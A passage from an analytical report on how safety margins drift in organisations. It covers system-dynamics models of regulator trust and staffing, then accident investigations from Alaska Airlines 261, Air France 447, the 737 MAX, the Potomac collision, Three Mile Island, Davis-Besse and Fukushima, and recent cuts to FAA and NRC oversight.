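In the base case, which covers ten years, the whistleblower speaks out around month 52, with little effect, and disaster follows around month 63. Everyone then becomes more careful and reviews safety practices, but the drive to do so has died out some 30 months later. The modellers raised and lowered each constant by 10 per cent. For the twelve constants that mattered most, that made 24 runs, and every one still ended in disaster. Larger changes did more:

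| Change to the base case | Result over ten simulated years |
|---|---|
| Start with perfect safety (1.0 instead of 0.7) | Slower drift, but no fundamental change |
| Reduce normal cooperation between regulator and company from 0.5 to 0.3 or less | No disaster |
| Lower the whistleblower's threshold from 0.72 to 0.56 | No disaster, but six episodes of whistleblowing |
| Double the effect of technical safety standards on industry standards | No disaster, though one is close by the end |
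| Combine less cooperation, a lower threshold and stronger standards | No disaster, and one episode of whistleblowing near the end |

A disaster occurs in this model when the likelihood of a dangerous event exceeds the capacity to prevent one. With the stronger standards, the likelihood had reached 0.43 after ten years and the capacity had fallen to 0.45, so the policy had probably delayed the disaster rather than prevented it. The rule also leaves out luck, so an organisation has a disaster as soon as likelihood exceeds capacity, whereas in the three-layer plant a badly weakened organisation could easily go decades without an accident.

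The result on cooperation needs the most caution. In the equations, cooperation only reduces the capacity to prevent disasters, so less of it can only help. A real regulator who keeps a company at a distance may also learn less about what the company's staff are doing, and in the shipping model knowing less increased accidents. The modellers recommend limiting staff moves between regulators and the companies they oversee, which might reduce misplaced trust without cutting off information.

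### Lyneis and Madnick on safety and learning

Drift can occur without a regulator's trust. In *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, Lyneis and Madnick (2009) simulated a generic organisation with a backlog of tasks, each with safety steps that take time. Little more than a fluctuating workload was needed to produce drift.

Several balancing loops respond to incidents and backlogs. When incidents become frequent, workers follow the rules more closely to protect themselves, and managers enforce them when incidents exceed an acceptable level. The organisation also learns from incidents and writes better rules. But when work piles up, staff skip safety steps to catch up. The company also adjusts its staffing to how long tasks currently take, with a delay of about six months.

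Lyneis and Madnick first raised the number of new tasks by 5 per cent from the fifth month and kept it there. When only the workers' concern for their own safety held incidents down, the incident rate settled permanently at a higher level. When managers also enforced the rules, the rate returned almost to its starting level, and the company hired people to do the extra work.

They then let the workload vary randomly around the same average, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. Safety held up at first, but around month 20 a sudden increase in the backlog started a slow decline that enforcement could not fully reverse. During a busy spell, staff skip safety steps and finish each task sooner. Managers plan future staffing around those shorter times, so when the workload returns to normal there are too few people to do the job properly. This shortage is harder to notice than one caused by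 a lasting increase in work, because each peak looks temporary.

The most effective policy was to set staffing as if employees completed every safety step, regardless of how long tasks actually took. With the same fluctuating workload, incidents fell and remained steady, but employees each completed far fewer tasks. Lyneis and Madnick did not include any productivity that a safer workplace might gain in the long run.

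Learning was a poor substitute for this policy. It improved the rules and reduced incidents, but with fewer incidents managers saw less need to enforce the rules, and staff under pressure followed them less. By month 36 the organisation had lost many of the gains. Even when learning was extremely effective, its gains eventually eroded in the same way. When the organisation combined learning with full staffing, it had the fewest incidents, and managers never had to step in.

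### From a model to a real firm

These simulations show that the assumed mechanisms are enough to produce drift, but not that they operate in any given firm. The confidence trap model's resemblance to the Alaska Airlines accident is not independent evidence for the model, because the modellers chose its constants to reproduce that case. The models also produce similar declines from different causes, namely shifting limits, a trusting regulator, and staffing based on rushed work. A declining safety record alone would therefore not show which of these was responsible, or whether it was something else.

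None of the three models includes automation, though the confidence trap suggests how it might matter. A more reliable machine would make common failures rarer, so the regulator would see less risk and accept weaker precautions. But in the same equations, fewer failures also mean higher productivity, so the company has less to gain by cutting safety and drifts more slowly. The overall effect would depend on the constants, and the documentation includes no run that tests it.

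Researchers could check some of the assumptions directly. One test of Lyneis and Madnick's account would be to compare the hours a company budgets for a job with the hours it takes when staff complete every safety step. If the budget shrank after busy periods while the job stayed the same, that would be evidence for their mechanism.

Locating a whole organisation on Rasmussen's diagram is harder. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) discusses this problem in software operations, where many useful measurements, such as effort and remaining margin, are shares of a total. When one share rises, others have to fall, so standard anomaly detection can flag a harmless trade-off as growing risk. Engineers also keep changing the software's structure, so a fixed set of measurements, or a model trained on them, may be out of date before a rare failure occurs.

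## Accident investigations in aviation

Modellers have to assume why people relax a precaution, but investigators of an airliner crash can read the paperwork and question the people who signed it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, did this for Alaska Airlines flight 261, and its findings correct Dekker's account in a few places.

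### Alaska Airlines flight 261

Airlines group maintenance tasks into packages. At Alaska Airlines, A checks were light and frequent, C checks were heavy and came roughly once a year, and until 1988 there were B checks in between. Mechanics greased the tailplane screw as part of these packages, so the interval could change whenever the airline rearranged them. NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003) gives the history:

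| Date | Greasing interval | What the airline changed | Known justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 flight hours | Starting point, at every second B check | Not applicable |
| 1987 | 500 flight hours | Moved the task to every B check | Not applicable |
| July 1988 | 1,000 flight hours | Abolished B checks and moved the task to every eighth A check | None found |
| February 1991 | 1,200 flight hours | Lengthened the gap between A checks from 125 to 150 hours | None found |
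| December 1994 | 1,600 flight hours | Lengthened the gap between A checks to 200 hours | None found |
| July 1996 | 8 months, or about 2,550 flight hours | Gave the task its own schedule, with no limit on flight hours | The manufacturer's new recommendation of 3,600 hours |

The investigators could not establish what justification, if any, the airline had offered for greasing the screw less often in 1988, 1991 and 1994. In 1991 and 1994 it may not have occurred to anyone that a justification was needed, because the instruction to grease the screw at every eighth A check stayed the same while the A checks moved further apart.

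Dekker writes that the interval rose from 700 to 1,000 hours in 1987. According to the NTSB, the airline shortened it to 500 hours that year and doubled it in 1988. The largest proportional increase therefore came early and was not a small step.

The 1996 extension, to 2,550 hours, is the only one with a known reason. The inspector who oversaw the airline for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepted it because the manufacturer had recently raised its own recommendation to 3,600 hours, which makes 2,550 look cautious. But the industry group that drew up the new recommendation had not considered the design engineers' original one, and the engineers did not know about the change.

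The interval between wear checks grew in a similar way. Alaska measured the play between screw and nut at every second C check, which in 1985 meant every 5,000 flight hours. (Dekker's figure of 2,500 is the interval between C checks.) By 1988 the airline was scheduling C checks by the calendar, and the wear check came every 26 months, or about 6,400 flight hours. In 1996 the interval went to 30 months. Because the aircraft were also flying more, the flight hours between checks rose by about half, to 9,550. The manufacturer advised a check every 30 months or about 7,000 flight hours, whichever came first, but Alaska had adopted only the 30-month limit. Under the hour limit, a check would have been due at least 1,800 flight hours before the crash.

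To justify the 1996 change, the airline gave the FAA the maintenance histories of five aircraft from a fleet of just over 40. The review identified two other greasing tasks with a record of trouble, and the airline put those on shorter intervals. The screw had no such record, and the airline and the FAA apparently took that as sufficient reason to check it less often. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the FAA, rejected this reasoning for any critical task and asked for a technical analysis of each one.

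Long lubrication intervals did not wear out the nuts by themselves. When airlines inspected their aircraft after the crash, Alaska reported problems on six of its 34, according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). US Airways, which greased the jackscrew just as rarely, had no reportable problems on any of its 62.

Poor greasing probably explains the difference. Most of Alaska's aircraft showed no excessive wear, so properly applied grease seems to have lasted the eight months. The mechanic who last greased the accident aircraft said the job took about an hour, but Boeing's documents and testimony put it at more than four person-hours. The NTSB concluded that he or others had missed or done badly more than one greasing. The long interval mattered because it left little time to recover from a bad job.

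The wear check in September 1997 was the last chance to catch the problem. The shift that measured the nut at its 0.040-inch wear limit planned to replace it, but three days later another shift's lead mechanic crossed out the plan because a reading at the limit was still acceptable. His team's repeat measurements were 0.033 inches. Investigators later found that this type of measurement could be wrong by as much as 0.030 inches, so neither reading could have reliably shown that the nut was safe.

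FAA oversight had also weakened. In October 1998 the FAA introduced a new inspection system that gave its staff so much extra administration that "nobody was out there looking at the carrier", according to the airline's former inspector. Eleven weeks before the crash, a supervisor in the FAA's Seattle office wrote that the risk of an accident at Alaska Airlines would rise without more inspectors. The NTSB judged that the FAA's surveillance had been deficient for at least several years, so the new system cannot be the whole explanation. After the crash, FAA inspectors found that the airline had no full-time director of maintenance or director of safety, although the regulations required both.

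Flight 261 clearly shows oversight shrinking. It also shows an unusual loss of understanding, since people no longer discussed the reasons for frequent greasing when they set the intervals. Automation was relevant only on the last flight, when the pilots used the autopilot for about 20 minutes, contrary to the checklist. The autopilot compensated for the jammed tailplane and hid how far out of balance the aircraft was, much as Bainbridge had warned. The NTSB criticised its use but did not list it among the causes.

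### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes before the trouble began, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit.

An airliner measures its speed with probes that face into the airflow. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the probes, and the speed on the captain's display fell within moments from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and automatic thrust control need reliable speed readings, so both disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The co-pilots had to start flying by hand, in turbulence and near the top of the aircraft's altitude range, just as they lost both their speed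 readings and this protection.

The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose by more than ten degrees, and the aircraft began to climb at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose somewhat. The speed reading on the captain's side became valid again after 29 seconds, when the aircraft was near 37,000 feet and still climbing. The stall warning soon sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither man mentioned it. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell, with its nose still up, until it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

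Lowering the nose early would have prevented the stall. The French investigators found several reasons why the pilots did not do it. The pilot flying may have mistaken the shaking of the stall for a sign of excessive speed. Guidance bars reappeared on his display and indicated a climb. When the speed readings became invalid again, the stall warning stopped, although the stall was getting worse. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators as attributing his abrupt movements to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection", which a lack of training made worse.

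Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable speed readings at that height. Both had learned stall recovery in their first hours of basic training. The industry assumed that pilots would retain this skill for decades, though few encounter the first signs of a stall more than a handful of times in a career. Bainbridge had questioned that kind of assumption in 1983, and experimenters have since tested how well manual flying skills last.

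The accident supports her argument about taking over from automation, but it is weaker evidence that understanding eroded. The co-pilots may have forgotten what they learned about stalls, but they had never practised flying this aircraft by hand at this height. They were also not complacent about the autopilot, since its disconnection was obvious and there was no hidden fault to miss. Crews in earlier incidents had lost their speed readings in cruise and kept control, so the lack of practice did not make a crash inevitable.

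The crash of Air France Flight 447 shows signs of organisational drift outside the cockpit. Over the previous year, the airline had recorded several losses of airspeed readings on its long-haul Airbuses. It had ordered new probes but had not yet fitted them to this aircraft. This was a slow response to near misses rather than a reduction in checking.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and MCAS

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

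Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. In the original design, the software acted only in extreme manoeuvres at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and the g-force were high, and it could move the tailplane by up to 0.6 degrees.

Test flights then showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed, so in 2016 the engineers extended MCAS to cover this. A slow aircraft does not generate strong g-forces, so they dropped the g-force condition. The tailplane also has less effect at low speed, so they let the software move it by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. MCAS could also act again after the pilot had corrected it. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the software used only one at a time.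 Each change solved a handling problem, but together they allowed a single faulty sensor to make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing relied on the pilots as the remaining safeguard. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that Boeing assumed they would respond to a false MCAS activation in about four seconds, although its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. Airline pilots had even less chance of responding in time, because most did not know the software existed. Boeing had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of extra simulator training, which made the aircraft easier to sell.

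The FAA could have challenged the four-second assumption, but it had passed much of the work to Boeing through delegated certification, in which a regulator authorises a company's own staff to approve work on its behalf. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the programme's 91 certification plans, or 87 per cent. The delegated work included the approval of MCAS. The safety assessment that FAA engineers had seen described the earlier version of MCAS, which had a limit of 0.6 degrees.

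The US House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, customers and pilots, according to the summary in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The committee also found that FAA managers overruled their technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so its judgements of motive need some caution, but the facts about the sensor, the larger movements and the omission from the manual are not in dispute.

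The 737 MAX crashes come closer to the three-part pattern than the other accidents here. Software gained more power over the aircraft, the regulator checked less of the design, and pilots did not understand what the software could do. But there is little sign that one part led to the next. The FAA had been delegating more of its checks for years, partly because its staff was limited, and MCAS had no service record that could have justified checking it less. The pilots did not understand MCAS because Boeing had never explained it to them, not because they had lost the knowledge through disuse.

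### Delegated certification since 2020

Congress responded by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the law forbids their managers to interfere with that work. Manufacturers have to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems. To address the four-second assumption, the law also requires the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates approval of a critical design feature.

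The law dealt mainly with design approval, but the next serious accident resulted from a manufacturing error. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel that covers an unused exit, blew off Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a nearly new 737-9, a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that Boeing workers had opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets, and had closed it without the four bolts needed to hold it in place. They had not recorded opening it, so no inspector knew to check it. The investigators blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its factory staff adequately, and also faulted the FAA's audits.

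In the door plug case, oversight failed without any growth in automation. The case also shows a limit of delegated inspection, and of any inspection that starts from the records. An independent government inspector working from the same records would have had no more reason than a Boeing employee to look behind the panel.

Boeing's delegated powers have since grown again. The FAA issues a type certificate for each design and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft built. It stopped Boeing's staff from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let them resume in alternate weeks. In July 2026 it announced that Boeing could take responsibility for certifying all new aircraft of both types, according to Scripps News' *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes after years of safety* (2026). Walsh's *FAA Allows Boeing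 To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (2026) reports that the decision followed an eight-month review of Boeing's production and quality systems.

This sequence resembles the confidence trap, in which a regulator relaxes after a quiet period. The review gives the FAA better grounds for relaxing than a quiet period alone would, provided its inspectors looked for unrecorded work on the production line as well as reading the records.

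The design reforms are still incomplete. On 20 October 2026 the FAA certified the 737-10, the largest MAX, which triggered deadlines for safety upgrades to US-registered aircraft, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadline* (2026). The upgrades include an additional source of angle-of-attack data. In 2022 Congress tied the deadlines to the certification of this model, so every delay to the 737-10 also gave airlines longer to upgrade the MAX aircraft they were already flying.

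### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter hit a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Data revealing the danger existed before the collision, unlike at Alaska Airlines, where nobody had kept the wear readings that would have shown the problem.

A helicopter route ran along the Potomac River, close to the approach path for one of the runways. Investigators calculated that a helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below a landing jet. The Aviationist's *NTSB Issues Preliminary Report on Potomac River Mid-Air Collision* (2025) describes a history of near misses around the airport. The NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 on which a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile of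 each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of those occasions, about two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically, but none collided.

These counts are less certain than they look, because later estimates conflicted with the first ones, which came from an FAA programme that pools safety data from across the industry. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explains that the NTSB set up a separate group to find out which signs of collision risk had existed before the accident, who had access to them and how people had used them. The precise number probably matters little here, since a tenth as many close passes would still have justified a review of the route.

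The NTSB's statement of probable cause for the midair collision over the Potomac River, quoted by Skores for CNN, names the FAA's placement of the helicopter route, its failure to regularly evaluate helicopter routes and the available data, and its failure to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. Those recommendations show that at least some people had noticed the danger and proposed a remedy. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (NTSB, 2026) also calls for better data sharing, which suggests that part of the problem was information not reaching the people who needed it, a pattern that Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy describes well.

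Daily practice also made the near misses seem normal. Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) reports that controllers relied too heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot agrees to watch another aircraft and stay clear of it. This worked thousands of times over the Potomac, and each success could reassure the controllers, even when the aircraft passed close together. On a dark evening, it depended on a helicopter crew identifying the right set of lights.

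The collision is good evidence for the normalisation of deviance, but not for a link with automation. People were separating the aircraft by eye, and the NTSB's recommendations include better collision-avoidance technology. It is also unclear whether oversight had declined, because the regulator may never have reviewed the route properly.

### One pilot at the controls

Accident investigators learn about the loss of a safeguard after an accident, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was able to study the safeguard of a second pilot in the cockpit while it was still in place. Under a proposal for extended minimum crew operations, an airliner would still carry two pilots, but one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. A more ambitious proposal would put only one pilot on board for the whole flight. EASA studied both because of advances in automation and the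 industry's needs, according to its project page.

A second pilot is a layer of protection because each pilot checks the other's actions and can take over if the other falls ill or asleep. Flight 447 shows the value and limits of this protection. The second co-pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend, which nobody would have done in a cockpit with one pilot, but he did not recognise the stall either.

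The accident also shows how little time a resting pilot may have to respond. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the aircraft had left its safe range of flight within the first minute. Under the proposal, one startled pilot would have faced that minute alone. A colleague woken from deep sleep might also need time before they could think clearly.

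The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre carried out the research on single-pilot flights, and EASA published the results in June 2025. The study found that, with cockpits as they are now built, a level of safety equal to that of a normal crew "can currently not be demonstrated", as quoted in African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. More research and new technology would be needed first, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025). The conclusion is formally the contractor's opinion, since EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* carries a disclaimer that the agency does not necessarily share its views. EASA nevertheless paused its work on rules for single-pilot flights.

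The test in the European study was whether one pilot could be shown to be as safe as two, so missing evidence counted against the change. This was the reverse of the burden of proof just before the Challenger launch. Nobody established that flying with one pilot would cause more accidents. Pilots' unions, which have jobs as well as safety to protect, welcomed the result, but the argument for caution does not depend on their motives.

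EASA will reconsider single-pilot operations once manufacturers have developed and rigorously tested "smart cockpit" systems, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. These systems would manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide an automatic backup. They would take over some of the second pilot's role in monitoring the first, but the lone pilot would have to supervise more automation than two pilots do today, without a colleague alongside to notice mistakes.

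## Accident investigations in nuclear power

### Three Mile Island

The calls to remove human operators, which Bainbridge answered in 1983, followed an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the emergency cooling for the plant's second reactor started automatically, as designed, but the operators reduced it, and about half the core melted.

In a pressurised water reactor, pumps push water through the core at a pressure high enough to stop it boiling. That water heats a separate supply, which turns to steam and drives the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, partly filled with steam, keeps the pressure steady. The operators at Three Mile Island had no gauge for the water level in the core, so they inferred it from the level in the pressuriser.

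At about four in the morning, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light on the control panel went out, so the operators believed the valve had shut. But the light indicated only the electrical command to the valve, and no instrument showed its actual position.

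About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps began forcing water into the reactor. The water level in the pressuriser was rising because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water up towards the open valve, even as the core was losing its cooling. The operators took the high level to mean that the reactor had too much water. Their instructors had taught them never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without a cushion of steam they could lose control of the pressure. Within a few minutes of the pumps starting, the operators had switched one off and reduced the flow from another.

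President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and college president. It concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not put most of the blame on them. Their training had prepared them for normal operation but hardly at all for serious accidents. Their simulator could not reproduce the combination of falling pressure and a rising pressuriser level. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not silence the trivial ones.

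The Kemeny Commission also found that people in the industry had known about the danger. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but it had still not done so when the accident happened at Three Mile Island thirteen months later.

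The Kemeny Commission thought that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, concentrated on equipment and licensing, neglected the people running the plants, and had no systematic way of learning from incidents. After years of operation without known harm to the public, the belief that the plants were safe enough had become a conviction, which is close to the confidence trap. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC set up an office to analyse operating experience, and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which organises peer reviews of plants.

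At Three Mile Island, the operators overrode a machine that was working, which runs against the idea that people trust automation too much. However, they also believed an indicator light despite contrary evidence, which is closer to automation bias. A pipe leading from the relief valve was unusually hot, a sign that the valve was open, but the operators discounted this because a valve had been leaking for weeks and they were used to high readings.

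*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) interprets the accident as a case of informal workarounds that had become standard practice. This interpretation fits the hot pipe, but not the decision to reduce the cooling, because the operators were following their training when they made it. Their understanding had probably not eroded either, since nobody had taught them about this kind of failure.

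### Davis-Besse

In 2002, Davis-Besse came close to a serious accident for the second time, this time because of corrosion. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* is the most detailed account, and in it the regulator's staff examined their own agency's failures as well as the company's.

Operators of pressurised water reactors dissolve boric acid in the cooling water because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the reaction. At Davis-Besse, the water leaked through a crack in a nozzle, one of the tubes that carry the control rods through the 6.63-inch-thick lid of the reactor vessel. Escaping water flashes to steam and leaves boric acid crystals behind. Dry crystals on hot steel do little damage, but in tests, wet boric acid had corroded carbon steel at up to 4 inches a year. A leak too small for the plant's instruments to measure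 directly could cause corrosion that fast.

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle in the reactor lid saw it tip sideways, which the surrounding steel should have prevented. Acid had dissolved a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches through the full thickness of the lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure, had kept the cooling water in.

The NRC and the industry had considered this danger in 1993 and decided that staff would notice a leak long before the lid became unsafe. Staff did notice the results of the leak, several times:

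| Sign | What staff at the plant did |
|---|---|
| 1996: a light dusting of boric acid on the lid, some of it rust-coloured | Blamed old leaks from joints above the lid, although they had found no leaking joints that year |
| 1998: more deposits, and a larger share of them red or brown | Blamed old leaks again, although they found only minor ones |
| From late 1998: boric acid on the coolers for the air around the reactor | Cleaned the coolers at least 27 times by May 2001 |
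| 1998 to 2002: boric acid and rust in the filters of the radiation monitors that help detect leaks | Replaced filters, moved the sampling points and installed extra air filters |
| 2000: "mountains" of acid on the lid, in which the inspection camera got stuck | Washed the lid with hot water, left deposits near the centre and restarted the reactor |

The explanation about the joints was reasonable at first, since plants of that design did have leaky joints. It became less plausible as the deposits grew while the joints leaked less, but by then staff had a routine for dealing with the symptoms. The engineer responsible for the air coolers would start planning the next cleaning as soon as one was finished, and other maintenance crews scheduled their work around the cleanings.

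Staff could inspect only 50 to 60 per cent of the lid through the small holes around its base. In 1990, engineers proposed cutting larger openings, but managers cancelled the project in 1992. Engineers revived it in 1994, and managers then deferred it at least 11 times. Some employees told the NRC task force that pressure to finish refuelling on schedule had made it acceptable to leave acid on the lid.

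The regulator had much of the same evidence. In 1999 it relaxed a rule that could have forced the plant to shut down when the radiation monitors were out of service. The NRC official managing the plant's licence did not know that the monitors kept clogging. The senior inspector based at the plant learned of the deposits on the lid in 2000 but did not follow them up or tell his supervisor.

NRC staff also spent less time at Davis-Besse than at comparable plants, partly because they considered it a good performer and were watching plants with more problems. In 1999 they spent 1,422 hours inspecting it, compared with a regional average of 2,558 for sites with one reactor. That year the NRC also closed the office it had created after Three Mile Island to study operating experience, and divided its work among other offices to save money.

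### The postponed inspection

In spring 2001, inspectors at another Babcock & Wilcox plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack can make a nozzle break off, leaving a hole in the reactor vessel. The NRC asked the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. By the end of November, every other Babcock & Wilcox plant had found cracks of some kind.

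FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown in spring 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant at the end of 2001, but after receiving more information from the company, the agency let it run until 16 February. Nobody considered corrosion of the lid, and most of the officials involved thought the company's promised precautions made the risk of a broken nozzle acceptable for about seven more weeks. A few disagreed because the predictions of crack growth were so uncertain.

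FirstEnergy had also given the NRC misleading information. In its presentations, the company disclosed that some acid remained, but not how much or what colour it was. It included still images of clean nozzles rather than the full videos. The NRC did not explain its analysis in the letter allowing the plant to keep operating, so an outsider could not check how much the decision relied on the company's account.

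The postponement probably mattered less than the failure to clean and inspect the lid properly in the years before it. At 4 inches a year, corrosion would remove about half an inch of steel in seven weeks. The task force thought accurate information in autumn 2001 might have led the NRC to find the damage a few months earlier. Proper cleaning and inspection in the late 1990s could have exposed the leak while much more steel was left.

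Davis-Besse is one of the clearest cases of drift in any industry, and automation had little to do with it. The clogged filters in the radiation monitors were signs of a real leak, but staff treated them as a maintenance problem. As with the shuttle's seals, more measurements would not have helped much unless somebody had interpreted them differently.

### Fukushima

At Davis-Besse, the regulator had incomplete information and failed to connect what it knew. The commission that Japan's parliament set up after the Fukushima disaster made a more serious charge of regulatory capture, meaning that officials had come to serve the companies they oversaw.

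On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. A tsunami then flooded most of the emergency generators and switchgear, and three reactors melted down. A parliamentary commission chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident man-made in its 2012 report. The nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its staff depended on the companies they regulated for expertise. According to the commission, both the agency and the plant's owner, Tepco, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power. Tepco did not prepare for such a tsunami, and the agency did not require it to.

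The commission's best evidence concerned a decision from the early 1990s, when a second regulatory body considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all power. It decided that they did not need to, then asked the companies to write the justification. This request suggests that the decision was more than an error of judgement, because a regulator that was merely mistaken would have had its own reasons.

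One objection to blaming regulatory capture is that it cannot explain why plants under the same regulators fared so differently. The Onagawa plant, run by another company, was closer to the earthquake's epicentre and met a tsunami of similar height. It shut down safely, largely because its owner had built it on higher ground. Weak regulation may have allowed Tepco's choices, but the company was free to make safer ones.

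Others doubt that the officials were acting for the industry. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that people throughout Japan's nuclear sector had assumed such an accident was practically unthinkable. Officials who shared that belief would have made many of the same decisions as officials serving the industry. This explanation is closer to Turner's and calls for a different remedy, because separating the regulator from the industry does little good if both keep the same assumptions.

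In his foreword to the English edition, Kurokawa added a third explanation, blaming habits of Japanese culture such as reluctance to question authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming culture excuses the individuals who made the decisions. Japanese courts acquitted former Tepco executives of criminal charges, finding that the executives could not reasonably have foreseen the tsunami. The company's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of 15.7 metres was possible, but the executives had asked for more research instead of building defences. A criminal court requires more proof than a safety regulator should, so the acquittal does not show that their decision was prudent.

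Fukushima is an imperfect example of drift because its safety margin was inadequate from the start. The original designers had planned for a tsunami of only about 3 metres. Research made the problem clearer over the years, but people were slow to respond.

The accident shows what can happen when operators rarely use a safety system. The first reactor had an isolation condenser, which cools the core without pumps. Its valves closed when the control circuits lost power, and for hours people at the plant misjudged whether the condenser was working. A separate government inquiry found that none of the operators on duty had ever used it in service, so they may never have had a chance to understand it properly.

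### The NRC's inspection cuts

In the United States, the NRC is now cutting inspections because of the industry's good record. Its current programme, the Reactor Oversight Process, dates from 2000. According to *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, it replaced an older system that critics considered inconsistent and overly subjective. Ratings under the old system had helped to justify the low inspection hours at Davis-Besse.

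Congress asked for greater efficiency in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. On 23 May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to remove unnecessary burdens from its oversight and concentrate on credible risks. The commissioners approved the main changes to safety inspections on 25 March 2026. Together with earlier savings and changes to security inspections, these changes reduce routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

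The commissioners' decision, which Herrera (2026) recorded in *Staff Requirements*, and the NRC's summary of it include these changes:

- A 175-hour engineering inspection takes place every three years rather than every year.
- The team inspection of how plants identify and correct their own problems also moves to every three years, with a smaller team and a narrower scope.
- The two inspectors based at each plant take over some work from regional specialists.
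- Inspectors work remotely when documents and interviews are sufficient.
- Inspectors document fewer problems of very low safety significance.

Security inspections will use about half as many resources as before. By 2028, the NRC will stop leading the mock attacks that test plants' guards and will instead observe companies leading them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

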